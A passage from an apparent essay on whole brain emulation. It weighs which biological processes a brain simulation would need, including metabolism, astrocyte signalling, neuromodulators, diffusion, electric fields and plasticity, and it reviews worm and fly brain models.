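Scanning a brain is harder because an electron microscope would not show the bond between the two proteins, which may be part of what distinguishes a synapse that will stay strong from one that is only strong at the moment. Tsokas and colleagues made the bond visible in slices with a stain that lights up only where the two proteins lie within 40 nanometres of each other. The pairs gathered in clusters about a micrometre across along the dendrites. Someone copying a particular brain might need a stain like this as well as a map of the synapses.

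### Blue Brain's models of energy supply

The Blue Brain Project's 2015 model of rat cortex did not include metabolism, but the project built separate models of how the brain supplies its cells with energy. These cover a small unit of tissue containing neurons, astrocytes and the blood vessels that feed them. Glucose enters from the blood, and both kinds of cell break it down. In these models, the astrocytes turn much of their glucose into lactate and pass it to the neurons as fuel. Researchers still dispute how much living neurons depend on this lactate. Astrocytes also store glucose as glycogen, which they can use when demand rises.

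To place the reactions realistically, the project's researchers worked with a Saudi university to reconstruct tissue from electron microscope images. They traced every axon, dendrite and astrocyte branch in a 220-cubic-micrometre piece of rat hippocampus and recorded the position of each glycogen granule. The granules tended to lie near axon terminals. This might mean that the terminals use more energy than the dendritic spines opposite them, but the researchers wanted more samples before generalising.

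In 2025, Polina Shichkova and colleagues published a much larger model from the same project, which connects the chemistry of energy supply to the spikes of a neuron. They used it to compare a young brain with an old one. The old brain's metabolism adapted less well to changes in demand, and its neurons produced abnormal spikes. Increasing the activity of the sodium-potassium pump was one of several changes that helped restore them.

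Researchers could use a model like this to simulate the chemistry under many conditions, find the range in which ATP hardly changes, and hold ATP constant only within that range. The comparison of young and old brains suggests that the range shrinks with age, so a constant that works for a young adult might be wrong for an eighty-year-old. But the simulated tissue contains only a few cells, so it can't show how the error would affect an animal's behaviour.

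### The case that a mind needs a metabolism

Several philosophers object to leaving out metabolism for more general reasons. Some of their arguments are about the resources a simulation would need or how it would behave, and others are about whether it would be conscious.

Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy limits undermine the idea that a mind could run on any material. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta explains Thagard's point that even if thinking is a kind of computation, carrying out the same computation in something other than neurons might take more energy than anyone could supply.

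Chirimuuta develops this into an argument about evolution. She calls a system practically medium independent if a description detailed enough to account for its behaviour could feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material. Digital computers achieve this by using almost none of the particular properties of their material, which wastes energy. A brain has to run on the energy its owner can get from food, so natural selection would have favoured neurons that use any helpful properties of their molecules. She cites figures of about 17 watts for the brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, roughly 120,000 times as much.

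The comparison is loose because the cluster was not simulating a brain. The argument also bears on a different premise, premise 5, because it gives a reason to expect that a digital copy of a brain would take a lot of resources to run. Such a simulation can still behave correctly, and the efficiency of living neurons does not show that a program has to include the chemistry that makes them efficient.

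Chirimuuta also has an argument that bears more directly on behaviour. Neurons communicate through chemicals that work only because particular proteins have particular shapes, so she thinks it makes no sense to call this signalling independent of its medium. Zoe Drayson replies that physical properties affect how any computer works, as electrical conductivity does in a laptop, but that another material could still carry out the same computation. Chirimuuta answers that engineers designed laptops to carry out formal rules, whereas nobody designed the brain to do so. The rules in a neuroscientist's model might describe the brain only because the model leaves things out.

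She is right that a successful model doesn't prove that the brain follows the model's rules and nothing else. But a simulation needs rules that predict what the brain does, whether or not the brain "implements" them in the philosopher's sense. A receptor's shape matters to other cells because it determines which molecules bind and how fast, and a program can store those rates. Similarly, the tadpole's pump depends on the chemistry of a particular protein, but two or three equations were enough to reproduce its effect on swimming.

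Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than its material, can accept most of the biology. If a metabolic process changes what a neuron does, they can add it to the description of the neuron's function. They only have to deny that the process must take place in living tissue.

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in a 2016 paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, that the way living things maintain themselves and keep a boundary between themselves and their surroundings helps to explain why they have a point of view. A computer that simulates these processes does not maintain itself through them. Even if its program tracked every molecule of glucose in a virtual brain, the computer would still run on electricity. This objection concerns consciousness, so it would stand even if the simulated brain behaved exactly as a real one would.

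The paper *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulations from duplicates, which gives a way to state the disagreement. A simulation has states that correspond to those of a mathematical model of its target. A duplicate must also have the same relevant physical properties as the target and work by the same relevant causes. A simulated forest fire can show which trees would burn, but it gives off no heat. An emulation in the roadmap's sense would count as a simulation under this distinction, because it represents voltages as numbers in a computer's memory.

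Chalmers argues that replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in the same way would leave the person's experience unchanged. Chirimuuta objects that a chip that perfectly matched a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it than an electronic substitute. Her objection is about behaviour, so experimenters could test it by putting artificial neurons into living circuits, as Szücs and his colleagues did with the lobster. Godfrey-Smith's claim is harder to test, because he and a functionalist could agree on everything the simulated brain would do and still disagree about whether it felt anything.

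## Glia, chemical signals, electric fields and learning

Ion pumps affect a neuron's signals as a side effect of keeping the cell alive. Most brain models also leave out processes that carry signals themselves or change how the brain responds in future. Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers still largely omit neuromodulation. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimated, for several of these processes, how likely an emulation is to need each one and how hard it would be to add.

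| Process | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Signals that diffuse between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Hormones and other body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and rewiring | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
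| Electric fields between cells | Possible | Medium |

Glia ranked near the bottom, but the evidence for them is now much stronger.

### Astrocytes and the fish that gives up

When an astrocyte becomes active, the calcium level inside it rises, often for several seconds, but it does not produce spikes. Its fine branches surround some 100,000 synapses in a mammal, so it could affect many of them at once. One signal that activates astrocytes is noradrenaline (norepinephrine), a neuromodulator that the brain releases during arousal.

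In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues described a behaviour in larval zebrafish that depends on radial astrocytes, glial cells that resemble mammalian astrocytes. They held each fish still above a moving pattern, which makes a fish try to swim along with it. Normally the pattern shifted with each attempt, as if the fish had moved. When the experimenters switched off this feedback, the fish kept trying for tens of seconds and then gave up for about as long. Calcium built up in the radial astrocytes with each failed attempt, and activating these cells artificially was enough to stop the swimming.

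Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the steps between the failed swims and the giving up:

1. Failed swims make a group of neurons in the hindbrain release noradrenaline, and the fish at first swims harder.
2. Noradrenaline also binds to α1 receptors on the astrocytes and raises their calcium.
3. The astrocytes release ATP into the fluid outside.
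4. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine.
5. Adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming.

They tested the chain by interfering with it at several points.

| Intervention | Fish (untreated, treated) | Time spent passive | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block α1 receptors | 16, 14 | Less | 0.0006 |
| Release extra ATP with a flash of light | 9, 10 | More | 0.014 |
| Block an enzyme that makes adenosine | 16, 16 | Less | 0.0008 |
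| Block adenosine receptors with caffeine | 15, 16 | Less | 0.02 |

The p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the effects were. Blocking α1 receptors did not reduce the initial burst of effort, so the astrocytes seem to control only when the fish give up. Drugs reach every cell, so Chen and colleagues also bred fish whose astrocytes had an extra pump to remove calcium. These fish released less ATP and stayed passive for less time, but otherwise behaved normally.

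*Science* published this work in May 2025 with two related papers that had appeared as preprints the year before. In one of them, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied slices of mouse hippocampus. In one set of control slices, noradrenaline weakened excitatory synapses by about 23 per cent. The researchers used a virus to delete the α1A receptor from nearly 90 per cent of the neurons, but this did not change the weakening. When they targeted the astrocytes instead, the weakening disappeared. The complete loss is surprising, because the virus had visibly reached only 76 per cent of the astrocytes. As in the fish, the astrocytes signalled to the neurons with adenosine.

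*Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) found that fly astrocytes can change which signals they respond to. In the nerve cords of fly larvae, astrocytes at first did not respond to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA. About three minutes after exposure to tyramine, an insect counterpart of noradrenaline, they responded to all four. Tyramine seems to make them respond to dopamine by keeping more dopamine receptors on the cell's surface. Larvae whose astrocytes lacked one of these receptors crawled normally but took longer to right themselves when rolled onto their backs. Cultured rat astrocytes also became more responsive to dopamine after exposure to noradrenaline.

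In the fish, some neurons detect the failure and others stop the swimming, while astrocytes provide a delayed link between them. The experiments support a narrower claim than Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought to Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out to Be in Charge* (2026), which describes astrocytes as supervisors of the brain's circuits.

The review *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* sets a demanding standard for such claims. It requires researchers to observe astrocyte calcium in an awake, behaving animal, reduce it by deleting a gene only in astrocytes, and detect a change in the circuit or the behaviour. The fish experiments come close, but they added a gene instead of deleting one. Lefton and colleagues did not test behaviour, and Guttenplan and colleagues imaged the astrocytes in dissected nervous systems.

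*Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes earlier mouse experiments with contrary results. Experimenters raised calcium in hippocampal astrocytes through an artificial receptor, or reduced it by deleting a gene, and saw no notable change in excitatory transmission. The method of raising calcium may explain some of the disagreement. Lefton and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation, because suppressing most of the astrocytes' calcium response affected transmission only when noradrenaline was present.

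Astrocytes also combine signalling with maintaining neurons. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how noradrenaline makes them release lactate, which supports neurons while a memory forms. A modeller who left out lactate, assuming it was only fuel, could therefore weaken the simulated animal's memory.

### What a model of astrocytes might need

A simulated zebrafish without the astrocyte pathway would never give up in the normal way, but restoring the behaviour might take very little. Let N be the level of noradrenaline and A the level of adenosine:

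dA/dt = (kN − A)/τ

drive to swim = N − A

Suppose failed swims raise N from 0 to 1 and hold it there, with k = 2 and τ = 10 seconds (invented values). Then A = 2(1 − e^(−t/10)), which reaches 1 after about 7 seconds. The drive is positive until then and negative afterwards, so the fish struggles and then stops. The equations do not represent individual astrocytes. To reproduce Guttenplan and colleagues' result, they would need another variable for how recently an astrocyte had received tyramine.

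This shortcut works only if many astrocytes act together. Chen and colleagues report that noradrenaline activates astrocytes widely and almost in unison, but add that the steps that follow could vary from place to place. Astrocytes also have small calcium events confined to single branches. If these affect particular synapses, a model would have to divide each astrocyte into many parts.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if it had to include glia. The amount of computing would increase much less, because calcium levels in glia change over seconds. If a program updated neurons every 0.1 milliseconds and glia every 100 milliseconds, each glial variable would need a thousandth as many updates as each neuronal variable. Even with ten times as many variables for glia as for neurons, the total number of updates would rise by just 1 per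 cent.

The estimate dates from 2008, when textbooks often said that the brain had ten glia for every neuron. A year later, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in human brains and found roughly equal numbers of glia and neurons. Storage might still increase tenfold if the fine branches matter, but the number of cells is no longer a reason to expect that.

### Neuromodulators and one wiring diagram with several behaviours

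About 50,000 neurons in the human brainstem supply noradrenaline to most of the brain through widely branching axons. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline usually act by starting chemical reactions inside the receiving cell. These reactions change how the cell's channels and synapses behave for anything from a fraction of a second to hours.

In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make the neuromodulator dopamine. Without treatment, the mice moved and ate little and died within weeks of birth. When they received L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, they became active and ate. The mice responded too quickly for much rewiring to explain their recovery.

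Neuromodulators also let one set of connections produce several behaviours:

- A worm on food alternates between roaming widely and dwelling in one spot, for minutes at a time. Steven Flavell, Cornelia Bargmann and colleagues found in 2013 that serotonin promotes dwelling and a neuropeptide called PDF promotes roaming.
- Serotonin makes a crayfish's escape neuron more responsive if the animal is dominant and less responsive if it is subordinate, as Shih-Rung Yeh and colleagues reported in 1996.

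The crayfish result is harder to model because the same amount of serotonin has opposite effects depending on the animal's social experience. A simulation would need to include both the serotonin level and the state of the cell that receives it.

In 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, William Schafer and colleagues published a draft map of neuropeptide signalling in *C. elegans*. They combined data on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons have a matching receptor, and where the cells' fibres lie. This network is much denser than the synaptic one, and some of its most connected neurons had barely been studied. The map shows which cells could communicate this way, but not when they release peptides or how strongly the receiving cells respond. Chen and colleagues, citing this map and the worm signalling atlas, write that such signals explain much of the activity that synapses cannot. The atlas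 supports this only in part, since neural activity in worms without most of these signals still differed from what their wiring map predicts.

If M is a neuromodulator's concentration, a channel's conductance might become

g = g₀(1 + kM)

where g₀ is the conductance without the modulator and k depends on the type of cell and its receptors. Storing the concentrations would be cheap. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a list of 272 signalling molecules with known receptors. With one value for each molecule in every cube of brain tissue 0.1 millimetres wide, a human brain of 1.4 litres would need about 380 billion numbers, or 0.4 terabytes at one byte each.

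Measuring k is a much bigger task. A 2023 atlas divided the human brain's cells into about 3,300 groups, which makes roughly 900,000 combinations of molecule and group. In most combinations the molecule would have no effect, because the cells lack its receptor, but experimenters would have to measure the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom's rating of "minor" therefore seems too low, and elsewhere in the roadmap they call the task a sizeable challenge.

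Sandberg and Bostrom also tried to estimate how many neuromodulators remain unknown. The human genome contains about 800 receptors of the main family involved, half of them for senses such as smell. In 2003, some 150 to 200 of the others were "orphans", meaning that nobody knew what binds to them. From these, they expected about 50 more transmitters. Missing one signal can matter a great deal. A brain model built in 1997 could not have included the neuropeptide orexin, which researchers discovered in 1998. They soon learned that people who lose the neurons that make orexin develop narcolepsy, which makes them fall asleep suddenly during the day.

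### Hormones and the chemistry of the body

Hormones travel in the blood, so they reach the whole brain within minutes, but their effects can take days to develop. In many species, castrated males fight and court less, and testosterone treatment often restores the behaviour. Some hormones also change the brain's wiring. In many songbirds, the regions that control song grow in spring as testosterone rises.

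A hormone's level is nearly the same throughout the blood, so a simulation may need only one number per hormone. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds whose levels mostly change no faster than once a second. This count is out of date. The Human Metabolome Database now lists more than 200,000 compounds, although many come from food or drugs or are only predicted. A computer can easily update even 200,000 numbers once a second, but working out which compounds enter the brain and what they do there is harder.

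The simulated body also has to respond correctly. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* describes zebrafish in low-oxygen water. Destroying their noradrenaline neurons greatly reduced the astrocytes' response. Stimulating these neurons for 60 seconds changed swimming and breathing in much the same way as low oxygen does. A brain model with a constant oxygen supply would never activate this circuit.

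### Signals that diffuse between cells

The fluid-filled gaps between brain cells are about 20 nanometres wide and make up a fifth of the brain's volume. Transmitters can leak out of a synapse into these gaps and reach other cells. The time a molecule takes to diffuse a distance r is roughly

t ≈ r²/(6D)

where D measures how fast it spreads. For dopamine in brain tissue, D is around 250 square micrometres per second. It therefore takes less than a millisecond to travel 1 micrometre, about a quarter of a second to travel 20, and 11 minutes to travel a millimetre. In practice, cells remove it long before it has gone that far.

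The table uses Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the ranges of two signals. The number of synapses within range is based on a density of one synapse per 2 cubic micrometres, as in the piece of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project mapped.

| Signal | Range | Synapses within range |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine from one release | 20 micrometres | About 17,000 |
| Nitric oxide | 100 to 200 micrometres | About 2 to 17 million |

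Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes. The roadmap calls it "nitrous oxide", which is laughing gas, but its figures are for nitric oxide. Male mice that lack the enzyme neurons use to make nitric oxide are unusually aggressive, so the gas affects behaviour. But removing the enzyme also stops nitric oxide from acting at the synapse where it would have been made, so the result does not show that its effect on more distant cells matters. Catherine Hall and John Garthwaite argued in 2009 that the real concentrations are far lower than early measurements suggested, which would also shorten the distance over which the gas acts.

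Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that nitric oxide might explain why strengthening one synapse makes it easier to strengthen others within 10 micrometres for about ten minutes. Christopher Harvey, Karel Svoboda and colleagues found a different explanation in 2008. A protein called Ras, which becomes active at the strengthened synapse, spreads inside the dendrite to neighbouring synapses. A model would need to include this effect, but could represent it as an interaction between nearby synapses on one cell, without simulating the fluid outside the cell.

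Simulating diffusion takes more computation for signals that travel only short distances, because the tissue has to be divided into smaller cubes. A whole human brain divides into 1.4 billion cubes 0.1 millimetres wide. Following dopamine in detail might require cubes 2 micrometres wide, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ of them, which is more than the number of synapses in Zador's estimate. A modeller could avoid most of this computation by giving each dopamine release a fixed range and rate of decay, but this could fail where the gaps between cells are unusually narrow or where fluid flows through the tissue.

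### Electric fields

Current that enters a neuron at one point leaves at another and returns through the fluid outside, slightly changing the voltage in that fluid. This change can affect a neighbouring neuron without a synapse, because a neuron responds to the voltage difference across its membrane. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling.

The effect of a single cell is tiny. A current I changes the voltage at a distance r by about

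φ = I/(4πσr)

where σ, the conductivity of brain tissue, is roughly 0.3 siemens per metre. A current of 1 nanoampere changes the voltage 20 micrometres away by about 13 microvolts. The current flowing back through the same cell would cancel some of this. A resting neuron typically needs a rise of 10 to 20 millivolts to fire, about a thousand times more. Fields can therefore matter only when many neurons act together, or when cells are packed so tightly that the current has nowhere else to go.

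In 2011, Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and colleagues applied weak electric fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the neurons' voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts but strongly influenced when the cells fired, especially if the fields varied slowly. This shows that neurons can respond to weak fields applied from outside, but not that they respond to the fields the brain itself produces.

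Flies provide better evidence from normal tissue. Their smell neurons sit in small groups, each sharing a hair. Chih-Ying Su, John Carlson and colleagues reported in 2012 that an active neuron inhibits its neighbour without a synapse, probably through an electric field, and that this inhibition can change how the fly responds to odours.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect such effects to remain local because most of the brain has enough fluid between its cells, and enough insulation around its axons, to weaken them. They also note that the nervous system seems fairly insensitive to everyday external electric fields. Experimenters cannot easily determine how much fields matter in an intact brain, because the currents that create the field also carry the neurons' signals. In a simulation, researchers could switch off the field without changing anything else.

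The roadmap estimates the cost as follows:

1. Fields in the cortex fade over about 100 micrometres, so the model divides the brain into cubes a tenth as wide.
2. A brain of 1.4 litres then contains 1.4 × 10¹² cubes.
3. Each cube needs two quantities with a direction, which take three numbers each, and six numbers for how well the tissue conducts in different directions.
4. At one byte per number, this comes to about 17 terabytes, which the roadmap rounds to 10.

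Storing more precise numbers, at four bytes each, would take 67 terabytes. Processing would be a larger burden. Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to require as much computation as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell. Their figures are from 2008 and assume that the whole brain needs the same fine grid. If fields matter only in a few tightly packed places, the simulation would need far less storage and processing.

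### What a brain without learning would lose

Some changes in synapses happen so fast that even the shortest simulation has to include them. If a synapse releases half of its available transmitter at each spike, three spikes in quick succession release 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the original supply. The supply then recovers, often within a second. These changes help the brain filter signals by their timing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating them takes one to three extra variables per synapse. For Zador's figure of 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 100 to 300 terabytes at one byte per variable, several times more than simulating the electric fields takes.

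Lasting changes usually develop over minutes to hours, but learning can start much sooner. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues showed that a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus can become a place cell after a single strong event in its dendrites. Inputs that were active several seconds before or after the event became stronger. A simulation of a mouse brain with fixed synapses could therefore become inaccurate within one lap of a track.

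A person with frozen synapses would be worse off than Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953. Molaison could hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no new memories of facts or events. He still improved at skills such as drawing while watching his hand in a mirror. Without lasting plasticity, he could not have improved at these skills either.

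In 1986, Richard Morris and colleagues tested learning more directly by giving rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. The rats learned poorly where to find a hidden platform in a pool. NMDA receptors also make dendrites respond to combinations of inputs, so the drug may have done more than prevent learning.

An emulation would also need plasticity to adjust to its body. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the spinal cord learns, so a scan of the brain alone would miss some motor skills. They suggest attaching a standard model of the cord and letting brain and cord adapt to each other. This might take months of simulated time, and the body might be almost paralysed at first. If the synapses could not change, it would stay that way. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid much of the problem and add little work, since the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons.

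A faulty learning rule, like a faulty rule for adjusting ion channels, could be worse than no rule. If it strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1 per cent every hour and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would be more than 6,000 times too strong after a year. Keeping synaptic strengths fixed would be safer for a short simulation, but simulating a year requires a learning rule that stays accurate or corrects its own errors.

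### New connections, new neurons and new insulation

Dendritic spines in an adult brain can appear or vanish within hours to days, although most last for months. Dendrites also grow and retract over months. Simulating this growth in full would require a model of each cell's shape and mechanics. Sandberg and Bostrom consider that technically difficult, but expect it to need little computing compared with simulating the electrical activity. A simpler program could create and delete synapses according to measured probabilities, but nobody has shown that this would preserve what an individual learns over a year.

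New neurons take more than a week to join a circuit, so Sandberg and Bostrom think a model could ignore them if it only has to be faithful for a few days. In adults, new neurons appear mainly in a few regions, such as the hippocampus. In 2009, Claire Clelland, Timothy Bussey and colleagues found that mice without new hippocampal neurons had trouble telling apart places that were close together, but not places that were far apart. Researchers still disagree about whether adult humans have such neurons. Shawn Sorrells and colleagues could not detect any in 2018, but Ionut Dumitru, Jonas Frisén and colleagues reported in 2025 that some adults have dividing cells that could produce them.

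Some glia also take part in learning. William Richardson's group reported in 2014 that mice unable to produce new insulating glia were slower to learn to run on a wheel with unevenly spaced rungs. The insulation affects how quickly spikes arrive, so a model could represent the change by adjusting each axon's delay.

### What to keep for a second, a day and a year

The table assumes that the simulation is of a healthy adult human brain with a simulated body, and that it has to behave as the person might have behaved. Entries marked J rest on judgement. The others follow from the timescales that Sandberg and Bostrom give or from clear effects of losing the process.

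| Process | One second | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Lasting changes in synapses | Freeze | Keep | Keep |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Keep the fast ones, such as dopamine, and fix the rest (J) | Keep | Keep |
| Astrocyte signalling | Fix at its starting level (J) | Keep as slow variables for each region (J) | Keep, perhaps in finer detail (J) |
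| Hormones | Fix | Keep those with a daily cycle, such as cortisol (J) | Keep |
| Nitric oxide | Leave out (J) | Keep on a coarse grid (J) | Keep on a coarse grid (J) |
| Electric fields | Leave out except where cells are tightly packed (J) | Same (J) | Same (J) |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Freeze | Keep if the person has to learn normally (J) | Keep |
| New neurons | Leave out | Leave out | Keep in the hippocampus, if adults have them (J) |
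| New insulation on axons | Leave out (J) | Leave out (J) | Keep as changes in delay (J) |

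## What simulated worms and flies show

If a brain model correctly predicts what an animal does, the parts its builders left out may not matter for that behaviour. Worms and flies are the best animals for testing this, because researchers have mapped nearly all their neurons and can stimulate or silence chosen cells in a living animal. A correct prediction is much weaker evidence if the modellers trained part of the model to produce that behaviour.

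### Four decades of worm models

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They pieced it together from sections of five worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The diagram includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, channels that join two cells directly.

Getting a simulated worm to move like a real one has been much harder. Ernst Niebur and a colleague modelled how the worm crawls in 1991. In 2005, the Virtual C. elegans project simulated its motor control, but used machine learning to fill in electrical properties that nobody had measured. Three later efforts made different compromises: OpenWorm, an open-science project that began around 2011; artificial neural networks that Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained in 2024 on recordings of worm neurons; and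 BAAIWorm, a model that Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published the same year.

| Model | Kept | Dropped or guessed | What it does | How the modellers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | Wiring, ion channels, muscles | Sensory feedback from the body; many channel properties, inferred from other species | Basic crawling | Against tracked worms and recordings of activity |
| Simeon's networks | Recorded activity of 284 worms | Wiring, senses and body | Predicts activity up to about 20 seconds ahead | Against the second half of each recording, after training on the first |
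| BAAIWorm | 136 neurons with realistic shapes, 14 kinds of ion channel, 96 muscles, sensory feedback | More than half of the neurons | Zigzags towards an attractive chemical | Against electrical recordings from five neurons, and activity across the network |

BAAIWorm is the most complete of the three, but the evidence for it is weaker than its detail suggests. Zhao's team used a computer to adjust the synapses until the network reproduced recorded activity, so the model was fitted to that activity and did not predict it. The fit is also loose. The model's correlations between pairs of neurons have a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model also has only 136 neurons, well short of a whole brain.

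When Zhao's team removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from their model, activity across the network broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well. They could not test neuropeptides this way because the model had none. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm model includes neuropeptides. Yet the worm signalling atlas contains pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through them.

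### Why 302 neurons have not been enough

In 2019, Klaus Stiefel and Daniel Brooks asked why nobody had yet simulated a whole brain successfully. They pointed to the worm, with its 302 neurons, and to the small stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have studied both for decades without fully understanding either, largely because the properties of their cells and synapses vary between animals and change over time. Stiefel and Brooks also objected that large simulations often lack a clear hypothesis, so no result could count against them.

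Zanichelli and colleagues put more of the blame on immature tools. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005. To make direct electrical recordings, they still have to cut open the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, so they have measured only a few cells this way. One of the largest sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, at 1.7 images per second.

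If the main problem is missing data, better measurements should steadily produce better models, but if it is variation between worms, pooling data from many of them may never produce a working model. Some studies find that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, so pooling could be risky even in an animal known for its regular wiring.

Simeon's results partly support the first explanation. For one type of network, each doubling of the training data reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.57. If this trend held, predicting about two minutes ahead (180 time steps) instead of 14 seconds (20 time steps) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. But these networks don't include the worm's wiring, so more data would improve them as simulations without making them emulations.

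In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed to measure how every worm neuron responds to its inputs by systematically stimulating the cells over thousands of hours of experiments. That would test both explanations. Until someone does it, attempts to simulate the worm are evidence mainly against premise 3, that researchers can read what a model needs from tissue. They provide little evidence about whether a model of cells would work if it had the right numbers.

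### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence that a very simple model can work comes from the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as identical point neurons. Each has a voltage v and a synaptic input g:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, the program adds 0.275 millivolts to g in the receiving cell for each synapse between them, or subtracts it if the sending cell is inhibitory. The receiving cell spikes when v reaches 7 millivolts above rest. Solving the equations shows that one excitatory synapse raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 have to act at once to make a resting neuron spike.

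The number of synapses comes from the connectome. Software infers each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues treated cells that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They took the electrical constants from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

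The model leaves out neuron shapes, gap junctions, neuropeptides, glia, learning, metabolism, all background firing, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues compared it with living flies in several tests. In the largest, they used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
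| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was correct for 95 per cent of the cell types. However, few types affect the proboscis, so predicting no effect for every type would have been correct for 87 per cent. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues checked, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent without the 106 from this test.

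Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and both predictions proved correct. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, which the synapse counts alone would not suggest, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

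Shiu and colleagues also randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the true strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. The true wiring had an advantage, because the researchers had used this same response to choose the 0.275 millivolts. Even so, a gap this large would be hard to explain if the strengths did not matter.

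The model's mistakes are useful too, because some of them can be traced to particular omissions:

- A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but not the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Nothing in the model fires without input, so it has no inhibition for Phantom to remove.
- A cell type called Usnea matters for feeding in flies, but the model predicted that it would not. When the experimenters blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, flies behaved as if these cells had been silenced. Usnea probably relies on a signal that the model leaves out.

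For premise 4, these results support leaving metabolism and upkeep out of short simulations. Each simulation lasted one second, and the behaviours were simple reactions to taste or touch. A one-second run cannot show whether the model would still behave like a fly after an hour, when the animal might be full, tired or used to the taste.

### Finding missing constants from a task

Giving every neuron the same electrical properties would probably fail in the fly's visual system, where detecting motion depends on some cells responding more slowly than others. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead looked for properties that would let the circuit detect motion. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. Many of the real cells do not spike, so the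 model neurons have smoothly varying voltages.

Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and left 734 numbers to be learned, which set the speed and resting voltage of each cell type and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They trained these numbers, together with a small network that read the output, until the system could detect movement in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity in the training.

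The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's eye respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets dimmer. The ten versions' typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established this preference. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion-detecting cells, would detect motion and that the cells feeding into them would not.

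The model needed both the wiring and training on the task to predict activity well. With the true wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, it still predicted the preference for light or dark, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Trained models that included which cell types connect, but not the detailed wiring, also predicted activity poorly.

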